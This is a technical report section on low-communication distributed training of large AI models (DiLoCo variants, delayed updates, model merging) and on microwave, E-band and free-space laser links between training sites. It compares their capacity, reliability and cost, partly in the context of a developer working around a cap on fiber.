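In Streaming DiLoCo, when a merged update for a fragment arrives, the site applies it to the version of the fragment that all sites last shared, then averages the result with its current weights. Douillard and colleagues tried delays of 1 to 20 steps on a model with 500 million weights. The loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to 10 steps. They recommend a limit of 5 steps, because in their simulation of a 100-billion-weight model longer delays did little more to keep the chips busy. In another test, one worker received its updates after one step and the other after a longer delay. Training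 was robust as long as the longer delay was under 5 steps.

For the reference model, the recommended limit of 5 steps is 50 seconds, but the whole payload takes 1,000 seconds to send at 4 Gbps. If the payload is split into 24 fragments, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, each fragment takes 42 seconds to send at that rate. Each update then arrives about four steps late, which is within the limit, even though the link is never idle.

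The fragments also seem to keep the training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes an attempt to train a model with 1.5 billion weights using a five-step delay and no fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

### Eager updates

A site can also let the transfer take a whole synchronization interval. In the simplest version, each site finishes an interval, sends its changes, and immediately starts the next interval. At the end of that one, it applies the merged update from the interval before. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, found that this works badly, and proposed a correction. A site already has its own latest changes, and only the other sites' changes are late. With M sites, each one therefore computes:

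update = (its own latest changes + the other sites' previous changes) / M

The test of this "eager" version used two workers, a model with 500 million weights, and H = 30. Each step took 0.08 seconds. The third column converts the same delay in steps to the reference model.

| How late updates may arrive | Delay in the test | Delay for the reference model | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
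| One step | 0.08 s | 10 s | 2.67 |
| One interval, simple version | 2.4 s | 5 min | 3.01 |
| One interval, simple version with a lower learning rate | 2.4 s | 5 min | 2.73 |
| One interval, eager | 2.4 s | 5 min | 2.69 |
| Two intervals, eager | 4.8 s | 10 min | 2.73 |

Training tolerates more delay when the interval is longer. When Kale and colleagues raised the interval, H, from 30 to 500 steps, the eager version's loss rose by only 2%. For the reference model, 500 steps take 83 minutes. The penalty also shrank with more training. For a model with a billion weights, the eager version's loss was 0.02 higher than data parallelism's after 25 billion tokens and 0.01 higher after 250 billion.

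The correction stops working with more sites. Only a site's own contribution to the average is fresh, and that share falls from half of its update with two sites to a sixteenth with sixteen. Each site also applies a slightly different update, so the copies of the model drift apart. In tests by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues on a model with 134 million weights, eager updates with two workers were nearly as good as ordinary DiLoCo (a loss of 2.946 against 2.941), but with sixteen they were much worse (3.445 against 3.143).

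The paper's own method, LACCO, avoids the drift by keeping two versions of the model at every site. Each site trains one version while the other's update is in transit, and all sites apply the same merged updates. With sixteen workers, LACCO reached 3.154, close to DiLoCo. It needs extra memory, and at H = 75 it fell further behind DiLoCo (3.103 against 3.016 with four workers). The largest model tested had 500 million weights. A developer with two large sites could use either method, while one with many sites would need something like LACCO.

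### Sites that fall behind

Some sites may run more slowly than others or lose their connection for a while. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test with eight learners on two generations of chips, where the slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest and speeds varied randomly by an extra 10%. When the syncer waited for every learner, the system spent 84% of its time on useful training. When the syncer merged as soon as one learner was ready, the system lost no time, but merging so few updates at once lowered the average score from 54.4 to 51.4 on text benchmarks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image benchmarks. Waiting up to one extra step for the others brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0, still without losing any time.

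After a longer absence, a site returns with badly outdated weights, which can cause sudden jumps in the loss. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that updates a returning worker gradually. It averages 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so the worker needs 400 steps to catch up on all of them, then another 100 to rebuild the running averages its training algorithm uses. The loss did not jump significantly when workers rejoined. Catching up this way takes longer than copying the full state from another site, but it spreads out the traffic.

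Reinforcement learning tolerates more delay. Sites that only generate attempts can use weights two to five updates old, which would be two to five hours if the training site released a new version every hour. There is still a limit, because attempts from older weights show less about what the current model would do. Common training rules therefore restrict the influence of attempts the current model would be unlikely to make.

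### How long the interval can be

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested intervals of 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps between exchanges. They used eight workers and a model with 150 million weights, which they had first trained conventionally for 24,000 steps. More frequent exchanges gave better results, but intervals shorter than 500 steps gave little further benefit. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was only 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. This corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.03, or 1%.

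In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested synchronizing every H steps, for H = 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300, at several model sizes. H = 1 was the worst setting, because DiLoCo's second update rule is not suited to running at every step. From H = 5 upward, the loss rose with H, but less steeply for larger models. They conclude that large models can synchronize quite rarely.

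The table shows the main comparisons, with each interval converted to the reference model's ten-second steps.

| H | Interval for the reference model | Model and number of copies | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 min | 10 billion weights, 2 copies | Loss 2.086, against 2.090 for data parallelism | Charles and colleagues |
| 100 | 17 min | 4 billion weights, 2 copies | Loss 2.26, against 2.25 for data parallelism | Douillard and colleagues (Streaming DiLoCo) |
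| 500 | 83 min | 150 million weights, 8 copies | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism | Douillard and colleagues (DiLoCo) |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 150 million weights, 8 copies | Perplexity 2.9% higher than at H = 50 | Douillard and colleagues (DiLoCo) |

The result at H = 500 makes DiLoCo look somewhat better than it is, because the data-parallel run used batches eight times the normal size, which reduces how much the model learns from each token. Training on the same amount of text with normal-size batches and eight times as many steps lowered perplexity to 14.72.

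Results from other small experiments are mixed. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports that eight copies of a 150-million-weight model, synchronized every 500 steps, matched data parallelism. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that, with four workers, DiLoCo's perplexity was better than data parallelism's at H = 128 (33.3 against 34.1) but worse at H = 512 (36.0). *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) covers intervals of 50 to 2,000 steps for another 150-million-weight model, this one trained from scratch. Performance fell as H grew, by 4.2% with the most robust merging rule.

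Researchers have had little reason to try longer intervals, since synchronizing every few hundred steps already makes the required data rate low enough for an ordinary internet connection. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adjusts the interval during training, reduced communication frequency by 27% compared with DiLoCo and leaves longer intervals to future work.

The longest interval in these tests was 2,000 steps, which would take the reference model about five and a half hours. One exchange a day would mean H = 8,640. The trend toward smaller losses at larger scale suggests that big models could tolerate long intervals, but the reference model has more than 6,000 times as many weights as the model in those tests, and extrapolating that far is risky. Tolerance for long intervals matters most for shipped drives, which take hours or days to arrive.

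A developer could instead make each step longer by using larger batches. With the same chips, a batch six times as large takes about six times as long, so a day would contain 1,440 steps rather than 8,640. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data parallelism, and that the best size grows with the number of copies. Beyond a certain size, however, larger batches stop helping and waste computation.

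### Merging only once

If the sites exchange nothing until the end, the link's speed and delay matter little. A trillion weights at 16 bits take up 2 terabytes, which even a 0.2 Gbps link could carry in 22 hours. The difficulty is producing a good model from copies that have trained separately for months.

Branch-Train-Merge (2022) is an early method of this kind. As *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer makes several copies of a trained model and continues training each on different data, such as code or scientific papers. The developer then combines the resulting specialized models by averaging either their predictions or their weights.

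Averaging the specialists' weights works only if those weights have not diverged too far. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a model with 7 billion weights that scored 31.3 on average across seven categories of tests. When they gave the specialists extensive extra training on their own subjects and then averaged them, the score fell to 6.5. Without that extra stage, the averaged model scored 36.9. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes such failures to specialists drifting into incompatible regions of weight space. Its remedy is to train each specialist on a mixture of subjects weighted toward its own, which keeps the specialists closer together.

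Newer methods avoid most of the averaging by keeping the specialists as separate experts within one model, called a mixture of experts. A small component called a router selects which experts process each token. Branch-Train-MiX builds such a model but then trains it jointly on all the data, so the chips have to be connected again at the end.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that joint stage. Every participant starts from the same public model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original expert, with the shared layers also frozen. Because all the new experts are trained alongside the same frozen copy, they work together when combined later. Each participant also trains its own part of the router. The models had up to 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active for any one token. The combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41% over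 31 tasks and beat a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

Morrison and colleagues extended the idea to the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. They trained experts in math, code, tool use and safety separately, merged them once with the original model, and then trained only the router, using 5% of the examples from one earlier stage. The merged model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. It did about as well in math (56.2 against 55.9) and better in safety (94.0 against 90.4), but much worse in code (49.9 against 59.6). It also needs more memory to run, because it has five 7-billion-weight experts instead of a single 7-billion-weight model.

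These methods suit a developer who wants to add skills to an existing model. They are less useful for building a frontier model from scratch, because all the experts start from the same trained model. In FlexOlmo and its successor, the experts also never learn from one another's data. A developer trying to get around a cap on fiber would still have to train the shared model first, either at one site or at several synchronized sites. The developer could then do the later, more specialized training at sites with almost no connection between them and merge the results.

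## Microwave and millimeter-wave radio

Telephone companies have sent traffic along chains of radio towers since the 1940s, and mobile operators still connect many masts this way. About 10.5 million such radios are in service, according to Ericsson's *Microwave Outlook* (2025). With equipment on sale in 2026, one chain of towers could carry the reference model's updates over hundreds of kilometers at 0.2 Gbps, and probably at 4 Gbps. Reaching 17 Gbps takes much more construction, and 1.6 Tbps is realistic only between sites a few kilometers apart.

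### What sets a link's capacity

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors:

C = B log2(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the width of the channel in hertz, the range of frequencies the link may use. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the received signal power divided by the background noise power. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 40 dB means the signal is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise.

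For a channel 80 MHz wide and an SNR of 40 dB, the formula gives 80 million × 13.3, or 1.06 Gbps. Real radios are slower because they use part of the channel for error correction and for gaps between channels. *Aviat Upgrades its Mission Critical Microwave Radio Platform to 3x Capacity*, from everything RF, gives just over 715 Mbps for one channel of a current radio at 11 GHz, where American channels are up to 80 MHz wide.

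Raising transmitter power increases capacity slowly, because capacity depends logarithmically on the SNR. Doubling the 1.06 Gbps through power alone would take 10,000 times as much power. Doubling the channel width would also double capacity, but with only twice the power, which offsets the extra noise in the wider channel. Fast links therefore need wide channels, which fit only at high frequencies. The whole 11 GHz band is 1 GHz wide. The E-band, at 71–76 and 81–86 GHz, has 10 GHz, and a single E-band channel can be 2 GHz wide.

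Engineers can also use the same channel more than once. A radio wave can vibrate vertically or horizontally, and an antenna that handles both polarizations carries two streams, which doubles the capacity. Extra antennas at each end can add more streams, a technique called MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output). The receiver tells the streams apart because each one travels a slightly different distance to each antenna, which works only if the antennas are far enough apart. For two antennas at each end, the best spacing is the square root of half the wavelength times the distance. That is 1.7 meters for a 1.5 km link in E-band, but 26 meters for a 50 km link at 11 GHz, which few towers have room for.

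### What sets its reach

A radio beam spreads as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB. Analog Devices' *E-Band Wireless Radio Links Deliver High Capacity Backhaul Solutions for 5G Networks* (2023) gives the E-band loss as 131 dB over the first kilometer, assuming antennas that radiate equally in all directions. A 30 cm dish concentrates the beam enough to recover about 45 dB at each end. In dry air, E-band links can cover tens of kilometers.

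Rain is the main obstacle. Analog Devices' engineers allow for a rain loss of 17 dB per kilometer to keep an E-band link working 99.99% of the time (all but 53 minutes a year) in a climate like that of most of Europe or North America. Rain that heavy cuts the signal about 50-fold every kilometer, in addition to the normal loss as the beam spreads. To keep the link working 99.999% of the time, they allow for 31 dB per kilometer. The international formula behind these figures gives a loss of only about 1.5 dB per kilometer at 11 GHz for the same rain that causes a loss of 17 dB per kilometer in E-band.

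Radios can adapt to rain by switching to a simpler encoding, which is slower but works with a weaker signal. According to Analog Devices, a link that sends 6.3 bits per second per hertz of channel needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB, while one that sends 1.6 bits needs 15 dB. Slowing to about a quarter of the speed therefore makes up for 19 dB of loss, which is what heavy rain causes over just over one kilometer.

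Oxygen also absorbs radio waves around 60 GHz, even in fine weather. That makes the V-band, at 57–66 GHz, unreliable for anything but short links. The E-band is just above it in frequency and avoids most of the absorption.

At lower frequencies, rain matters less and the curve of the Earth limits the length of a hop. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Abdu Jyothi and colleagues, 2018), a design for a very fast radio network across the United States, gives two formulas for the clearance a beam needs at the middle of a hop D kilometers long. The ground bulges upward by D² / (50K) meters, where K is about 1.3 and accounts for the slight bending of the beam in air. The beam also needs 8.7 × √(D/f) meters of open space around it, called the Fresnel zone, at a frequency of f gigahertz.

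A 50 km hop at 11 GHz needs 38 meters of clearance for the Earth's bulge and 19 meters for the Fresnel zone, so over flat, treeless ground the antennas must be about 57 meters up at both ends. A 100 km hop needs antennas 180 meters up. A 3 km hop in E-band needs less than two meters, so rooftops or short masts are enough.

| Band | Typical hop | Speed of one link | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
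| 6–11 GHz | 20–100 km | about 1 Gbps, up to 10 with many channels | On sale |
| E-band, 71–86 GHz | 1–3 km | 10–20 Gbps | On sale |
| W-band, 92–114 GHz | about 90% of E-band | Similar to E-band | Trials |
| D-band, 130–175 GHz | about 60% of E-band | Similar or higher | Research |

### Trials

Engineers have sent far more than 20 Gbps by radio, but mostly over very short distances. In late 2018, Ericsson and Deutsche Telekom reached 40 Gbps over 1.4 km in Athens. According to Microwave Journal, they ran four 10 Gbps radios in parallel on two 2 GHz channels, using both polarizations of each. The parts were mature, but the combined system was not on sale.

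The same companies then exceeded 100 Gbps over 1.5 km, as Geelen describes in *Deutsche Telekom and Ericsson top 100Gbps over microwave link*. This time they used MIMO to send eight streams through a single 2.5 GHz channel, with peaks of 140 Gbps. Geelen reports availability above 99.995%, which allows at most 26 minutes of outage a year, but a trial in Athens in April is weak evidence that a link would meet that standard.

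The fastest of these links is also the shortest. In 2026, Fraunhofer HHI's *World Record in Wireless Terahertz Transmission* reported a rate of 221.5 Gbps at 300 GHz over 500 meters in Berlin. A developer could use such a link to cross a road or a river, but a 500 km route would need a thousand of them end to end.

Two trials covered distances closer to those between training sites. ISPreview's *World Record* (2016) describes how German researchers sent 6 Gbps over 36.7 km in E-band, between high points in Cologne and Wachtberg, using a transmitter of up to 1 watt, which is strong for this band. In January 2018 the defense company Northrop Grumman sent 100 Gbps over 20 km in Los Angeles for a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Microwave Journal's *NGC DARPA Set New Standard for Wireless Transmission Speed*. The link used two antennas with two polarizations each,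 which gave four streams of 25 Gbps, each in a 5 GHz channel. For short periods, it ran without errors at up to 91 Gbps. The program's next phase aimed for 100 Gbps over 100 km between an aircraft and the ground.

These links would not hold such speeds in bad weather. Heavy rain can weaken the signal by 17 dB per kilometer, so 5 km of it along the path would add 85 dB of loss, which no transmitter could make up. Elve (2026), an American amplifier maker, tested an amplifier with Nokia radios in March 2026 and reported more than ten times the power of the strongest such radios on the market, at 10 Gbps, but gave no distance. Ten times the power is 10 dB, which would triple the range in dry air but add only about 600 meters in such rain.

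### Products

Commercial long-distance radios are much slower than those used in these trials. Nokia's *Extend the reach of your broadband network with microwave backhaul* describes a unit that combines a 6 GHz channel with an 11 GHz channel to carry up to 1.2 Gbps on links of up to 50 km. Aviat Networks (2026) lists up to 2.5 Gbps for a single outdoor unit. Operators get higher data rates by connecting several radios to the same dish. Rallies' *Aviat Networks Launches $250M Long-Haul Microwave Portfolio with 50% Capacity Boost* reports that Aviat's newest long-haul system delivers over 10 Gbps per antenna and is due to ship in the third quarter of 2026.

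Most E-band products carry about 10 Gbps. Huawei advertises 12.5 Gbps for a radio that won design awards in August 2026. Ericsson gets 10 Gbps from a 1 GHz channel using both polarizations, and 20 Gbps from a 2 GHz channel. Nokia offers up to 25 Gbps by pairing E-band with a lower band. The lower band keeps some traffic moving when rain blocks the E-band signal, but it does not extend the E-band signal's range.

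### What trading networks carry

The best-known long radio chains connect the financial exchanges of Chicago and New Jersey, where traders pay for microwave links because their delay is slightly lower than fiber's. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) used license filings to reconstruct nine complete chains between two data centers 1,186 km apart. Eight of the chains had between 22 and 33 towers, and the ninth had 74. The fastest network mainly used 11 GHz, with a median hop of 48.5 km. A slightly slower rival used 6 GHz and a median hop of 36 km, which made it less sensitive to weather.

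These networks carry very little data. McKay Brothers' *Low Latency Private Bandwidth and Global Reach* lists a 10 Mbps service between Illinois and New Jersey, a twentieth of the lowest reference rate. But each customer buys only a share of the network, and traders need little capacity, so the Chicago chains are better evidence about distance and reliability than about capacity. The *cISP* paper estimates that a line of towers can carry about 1 Gbps. Over the short distances between New Jersey's exchanges, ICE's *New Jersey Metro* advertises a 5 Gbps route that combines millimeter-wave radio and lasers.

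Microwave links built for financial trading are less reliable than a telephone company would expect. Dice's *Microwaves Could Solve Need for Long-Haul, Low-Latency Networks* reports that McKay's chain worked 99% of the time during trading hours one winter. Markets Media's *CME and Nasdaq Launch Microwave Link* gives a design target of 99.7% for another link.

According to the *cISP* paper, one Chicago–New Jersey microwave chain lost an average of 16.1% of its packets over eleven days in 2012 that included Hurricane Sandy, although the median loss was 1.4%. Its builders had left out most error correction to save microseconds. A developer moving model updates could tolerate the delay and restore it. Without error correction, ordinary transfer software would slow down by far more than the percentage of packets lost, because it treats lost packets as a sign of congestion.

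### A 500 km route

A chain works only when every hop works. If n hops fail independently and each has an availability of A, the chain has an availability of Aⁿ. At 99.99% per hop, ten hops give 99.9% and a hundred give 99%, or about three and a half days of outage a year. For the trading networks, with about 25 hops, a target of 99.7% for the chain corresponds to 99.99% per hop, and McKay's 99% to 99.96%.

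The formula is somewhat pessimistic about rain, since one storm often blocks several neighboring hops at the same time and their outages overlap.

The table compares two chains between sites 500 km apart. It assumes 50 km hops in the low bands and 3 km hops in E-band, the longest that Analog Devices calls common. The prices are rough and come from Analog Devices, which sells E-band components, and from *cISP*, whose figures date from 2018.

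| | Low band (6–11 GHz) | E-band |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 10 | 167 |
| Towers or masts | 11 | 168 |
| Speed in good weather | 1.2 Gbps, or about 10 with the newest radios | 10–20 Gbps |
| Radios | $0.5–1.5 million for 1–2 Gbps | $1.5 million |
| New towers at $100,000 each | $1.1 million | $16.8 million |
| Availability at 0.9999 per hop | 99.9% | 98.3% |

The low-band chain is cheap. Renting space on existing towers costs $25,000–50,000 per tower per year, or about $0.3–0.6 million a year in total. With ordinary radios, the chain carries 1.2 Gbps, which is six times the lowest reference rate (0.2 Gbps) but less than a third of the next (4 Gbps). A 10 Gbps system would more than meet the 4 Gbps rate if the developer can license enough channels, but neither version reaches 17 Gbps.

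The E-band chain is faster but harder to build. The 98.3% availability in the table applies only at low speeds, because Analog Devices' figure of 99.99% availability over 3 km assumes a link of about 1 Gbps. Ericsson's 10 Gbps links run at full speed 99.9% of the time, so a chain of 167 hops would run at full speed about 85% of the time. The rest of the time, the chain would be only as fast as its slowest hop. This gives a sustained capacity of about 8.5 Gbps with 1 GHz channels and 17 Gbps with 2 GHz channels.

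Low-communication training depends only on average throughput, so the chain comfortably meets the 4 Gbps rate. It has no margin at 17 Gbps, but adding the second 2 GHz channel, as Ericsson and Deutsche Telekom did in Athens, would raise its sustained capacity to about 34 Gbps.

The E-band chain would cost about $18 million if every tower were new. At the Fiber Broadband Association's 2025 prices, 500 km of fiber would cost $13 million on poles or about $30 million underground, and one pair of strands could carry 51 Tbps. Short masts should cost less than the average tower, but the developer would still need 168 places to put them, each with power and a clear line of sight to the next. Over long distances, E-band makes little sense except to avoid a cap on fiber. Sites 10 km apart need only four hops, which makes radio a cheap and ordinary choice.

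### Can a developer keep adding links?

A developer can add capacity by building several chains side by side. Splitting traffic among them wastes little of that capacity, since Ericsson's *Microwave Outlook 2026 report* (2026) found that one method of combining radio links used more than 99% of their total capacity. If a developer could add chains without limit, radio could match any reference rate.

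That argument holds up to a few tens of gigabits per second. Traders already run nearly 20 parallel networks between New York and Chicago. *cISP* modeled a route from Illinois to California, repeatedly finding the shortest chain of existing towers and then removing those towers. After 20 rounds, the path was still only 15% longer than a straight line.

If towers stand in k parallel rows and each has a separate dish for every tower at the next hop, they provide k² links per hop instead of k. Five rows of 1 Gbps links would provide 25 Gbps, enough for the 17 Gbps rate. But the radios cost about $150,000 per gigabit per hop, so even 17 Gbps over ten hops would cost about $25 million, nearly as much as burying fiber.

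Interference limits how far this arrangement can scale. Two dishes on one tower that use the same frequency must point at least 6 degrees apart, so with 50 km hops the rows must be more than 5 km apart. Reaching 1.6 Tbps with 1 Gbps links would take 40 rows, which would cover a strip over 200 km wide. The outermost towers would be below one another's horizon, so the k² arrangement would no longer work.

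Faster links would reduce the number of rows of towers, but they use up the spectrum. Ericsson's *Microwave Outlook* (2024) gives the 11 GHz band as 10.7–11.7 GHz. A link normally sends in one half of the band and receives in the other, which leaves room for six 80 MHz channels in each direction. With two polarizations and 715 Mbps per stream, the entire band carries 8.6 Gbps each way. Even with links that fast, 1.6 Tbps would take 187 links per hop, or 14 rows of towers with 14 large dishes on each tower facing each way. Dishes have the clearest view from the top of a tower, but the structure can bear the least extra load there.

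The developer would also have to share these bands. American licenses go to the first applicant and protect existing links from newcomers. Each licensed link is listed in a public database, which matters for detection. The Fast Mode's *Aviat Unveils Ultra High Power Indoor Microwave Radio* reports about 90,000 links at 6 GHz in the United States. Regulators there have also opened the band to Wi-Fi, and governments are studying parts of the 7, 8 and 15 GHz bands for mobile phones. Equipment makers keep finding ways to fit in more traffic. Huawei announced in November 2026 that it could quadruple the use of a band by letting dishes point closer together, but the result was 3 Gbps per site.

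E-band has more usable spectrum. Its beams are about one degree wide, so neighboring links seldom interfere. In Ericsson's simulation of 1,619 links in three dense European city networks, 96% could use a full 2 GHz channel. But the band has only two such channels and one of 1 GHz, so a single path can carry about 50 Gbps using both polarizations. Carrying 1.6 Tbps would take 32 parallel chains, or about 5,400 masts over 500 km. The eight-stream equipment from Athens could cut this to about eight chains, but its hops were half as long, so the route would still need about 2,700 masts.

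Narrow beams also need steady masts, because a slight tilt can point the beam past the receiver. Mounting the antenna halfway up a tower reduces the tilt by about half, according to Ericsson, but the antenna is then lower. Satellite operators have begun to use E-band for links to the ground. About 90 satellites could transmit toward the same area on one frequency at once, so regulators will have to limit their power to protect links between masts. W-band radios are still in trials, but the band would add nearly twice as much spectrum as E-band has.

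## Laser links through the air

Radio runs out of spectrum well before 1.6 Tbps. The infrared band that most long-distance fiber equipment uses is over 4,000 GHz wide, compared with 10 GHz for the whole radio E-band, and requires no license. Researchers have reached 13 Tbps over 10 km with free-space optics, but the best-known products carry 20–25 Gbps, and dense fog stops any such link.

### How a link works

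At each end of a link, a terminal on a roof or mast holds a small telescope. The sending telescope widens the light from an optical fiber and aims it at the other terminal, where the receiving telescope focuses it into another fiber. Since the link begins and ends in fiber, it can use the same amplifiers and transceivers as a fiber cable. Transceivers turn data into light and back.

A laser beam spreads as it travels. Its width in meters is the distance in kilometers times the spreading angle in milliradians, according to *Prediction methods required for the design of terrestrial free-space optical links* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A beam that spreads by 0.1 milliradians is 1 meter wide after 10 km. A receiver 10 cm across then catches a hundredth of the light, a loss of 20 dB. An E-band radio beam one degree wide would be 175 meters across at that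 distance.

A narrow beam wastes less light but is harder to aim. If the sending terminal in this example tilts by 0.1 milliradians, the beam moves a meter and misses the receiver. At the other end, the light has to enter a fiber core about 8 thousandths of a millimeter wide. Terminals usually steer in two stages, with motorized mounts or mirrors (van Vliet, van den Hout and colleagues, 2026, *High-Capacity Urban Terrestrial Free-Space Optical Communication Links at km-Scale*). A camera or a four-part detector tracks the incoming light, and a control loop keeps correcting the aim.

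Most products encode data only by varying the brightness of the light. Coherent transmission, which is standard in long-distance fiber, also encodes data in the phase of the light wave. It works through air too, as does sending many wavelengths at once, but eye-safety rules limit the beam's total power, which the wavelengths have to share. If 22 wavelengths share 1 watt, each gets about 45 milliwatts. Verma, Singh and Mallik (2024), in *Maximum Spectral Efficiency of Adaptive Coherent Terrestrial FSO Links*, expect this to become a constraint as links add wavelengths. Regulators allow about 100 times as much power at 1,550 nanometers, where fiber equipment works, as at the shorter wavelengths of cheaper lasers.

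A laser beam also needs less open space than a radio beam. It must clear obstacles by only its own radius, which is half a meter in this example, while a 50 km microwave hop needs 19 meters of clearance for its Fresnel zone. Because the Earth curves, the terminals for a 20 km laser hop over flat ground must still be about 7 meters up, plus the height of any trees or buildings in between.

### Fog, turbulence and obstructions

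Fog is the worst problem. Its droplets are about as large as the wavelength of the light or larger, so they scatter the beam strongly. Radio waves are much longer and mostly pass through. ITU gives a formula for the loss:

loss in dB per km = (17 / V) × (0.55 / λ)^q

V is the visibility in kilometers and λ is the wavelength in micrometers. The exponent q falls from 1.6 in very clear air to 0 when visibility is 500 meters or less. The table shows the formula's results for light at 1.55 micrometers.

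| Air | Visibility | Loss per km | Loss over 4.6 km | Share of light remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 23 km | 0.2 dB | 0.9 dB | 82% |
| Haze | 2 km | 4.3 dB | 20 dB | 1% |
| Fog | 500 m | 34 dB | 156 dB | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Dense fog | 200 m | 85 dB | 391 dB | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

In dense fog, the loss is 17 / 0.2 = 85 dB per kilometer, or 391 dB over 4.6 km. By this formula, a 1-watt laser, which emits about 8 × 10¹⁸ photons per second, would probably not get one photon across that distance in the age of the universe.

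More power hardly helps. Ten times the power makes up for 10 dB of loss, which adds about 120 meters of range in dense fog. Shorter hops help much more. A 20 km link that can lose 30 dB to the weather and still work fails once visibility drops below about 4 km, which is only haze. A 1 km link with the same margin works until visibility drops to about 540 meters.

Rain is less harmful. A downpour of 25 mm per hour costs roughly 8–12 dB per kilometer, depending on the size of the drops.

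In clear weather, the main difficulty is turbulence. Warmer and cooler pockets of air bend light by different amounts. Pockets larger than the beam push it off target, while smaller ones distort it, so the received power flickers within milliseconds. The ITU estimates that the resulting loss over 1 km ranges from 0.4 dB in weak turbulence to 12 dB in strong turbulence.

Wind and uneven heating also move the buildings that hold the terminals. Tracking corrects most of this movement, but the ITU recommends fixing terminals to a solid wall or the top of a single column. Along the path, trees can grow by up to a meter a year, hot air from roof vents adds turbulence, and new buildings can block the beam altogether. Links across river valleys or open sea often meet more fog.

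### Demonstrations

A permanent test link in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, crosses the city center between two rooftops 4.6 km apart. In *5.7 Tb/s Transmission*, van Vliet, van den Hout and colleagues (2025) reached 5.7 Tb/s over this link using 22 wavelengths and 1 watt of power.

The 5.7 Tbps figure is the sum of many brief samples and was not measured on a continuous service. The transmitter produced only three data-carrying wavelengths at a time and filled the other channels with noise. The researchers moved these three wavelengths across the band, recorded 25 samples of 10 microseconds on each channel, and decoded the recordings afterward. One full measurement covered 5.5 milliseconds of signal. Three measurements within about 30 hours gave totals of 5.65 to 5.69 Tbps. The experiment is good evidence that city air can carry this much data in favorable conditions. The terminals were prototypes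 of a commercial product and work with ordinary coherent transceivers, so a developer would not need laboratory equipment to build something similar.

*Experimental Investigation of Availability* (van Vliet, van den Hout and colleagues, 2025) reports how weather affected the same link, sampled at three wavelengths for just over six days in October 2024. Together, the three wavelengths could carry 500 Gbps about 92% of the time. On the worst day, the link was down for a quarter of the time. Most of the outages came when fog and heavy rain blocked the signal completely, and outside those periods availability was 99%.

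Stronger error correction could have prevented 43% of the remaining outages, but it would have made the link 40% slower. A telephone company might accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one for training because the developer would lose 200 Gbps to gain less than half a percentage point of availability.

*Coherent Free-Space Optical Communications with Concurrent Turbulence Characterization in a Terrestrial Urban Link* (van Vliet, van den Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, which ran for 19 days in August and September 2025 and used a separate instrument to measure turbulence along the same path. Turbulence peaked in the afternoon and made the data rate vary more, but the ten-minute average for the single wavelength stayed above 110 Gbps except when fog or rain blocked the beam. An update that takes minutes to send would average out this variation in the same way.

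The highest total speed, 13.16 Tbps including error-correction data, comes from an older German experiment. *13.16 Tbit/s Free-space Optical Transmission over 10.45 km* (Dochhan, Richerzhagen and colleagues, 2019) describes a link that used 54 wavelengths. Commercial transceivers decoded the test signals as they arrived, two channels at a time, for two minutes per channel. Each test channel carried 276 Gbps, of which 200 Gbps was useful data.

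Dochhan and colleagues also compared a fast encoding with one that was half as fast. The fast encoding delivered 61% of the 10-millisecond intervals without errors, and the slow one delivered 99.5%. Nearly all of the fast encoding's other intervals were damaged but not completely lost. Even if the receiver discarded every damaged interval, the fast encoding would deliver about 123 Gbps and the slow one about 100 Gbps. A developer whose software resends missing data would therefore get more data through with the fast encoding, even though it is less reliable.

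Longer links are possible between high points. *Tbit/s line-rate satellite feeder links enabled by coherent modulation and full-adaptive optics* (Horst, Bitachon and colleagues, 2023) describes a 53 km link in Switzerland that carried up to 0.94 Tbps of useful data on a single wavelength. The beam ran from a building at 3,700 meters on the Jungfraujoch to an observatory near Bern at 895 meters. To correct for turbulence, the receiver measured the distortion of the incoming light and reshaped a flexible mirror 1,500 times a second. Even so, the received power varied more than 100-fold during a series of measurements. As in Eindhoven, a computer decoded the samples afterward.

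*World's First Successful 2 Tbit/s Free-Space Optical Communication Using Small Optical Terminals* (2025), from the Japanese government research institute NICT, reports a slower but more practical system. It sent a test signal one way across 7.4 km of Tokyo on five wavelengths of 400 Gbps each. The terminals weighed 13 and 28 kg, and the system used small transceivers designed for datacenters. NICT's December 2025 list of earlier experiments includes nothing faster than the German result. The longest link on the list, a Chinese one from 2025, carried 112 Gbps over 104.8 km at Qinghai Lake.

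### Products

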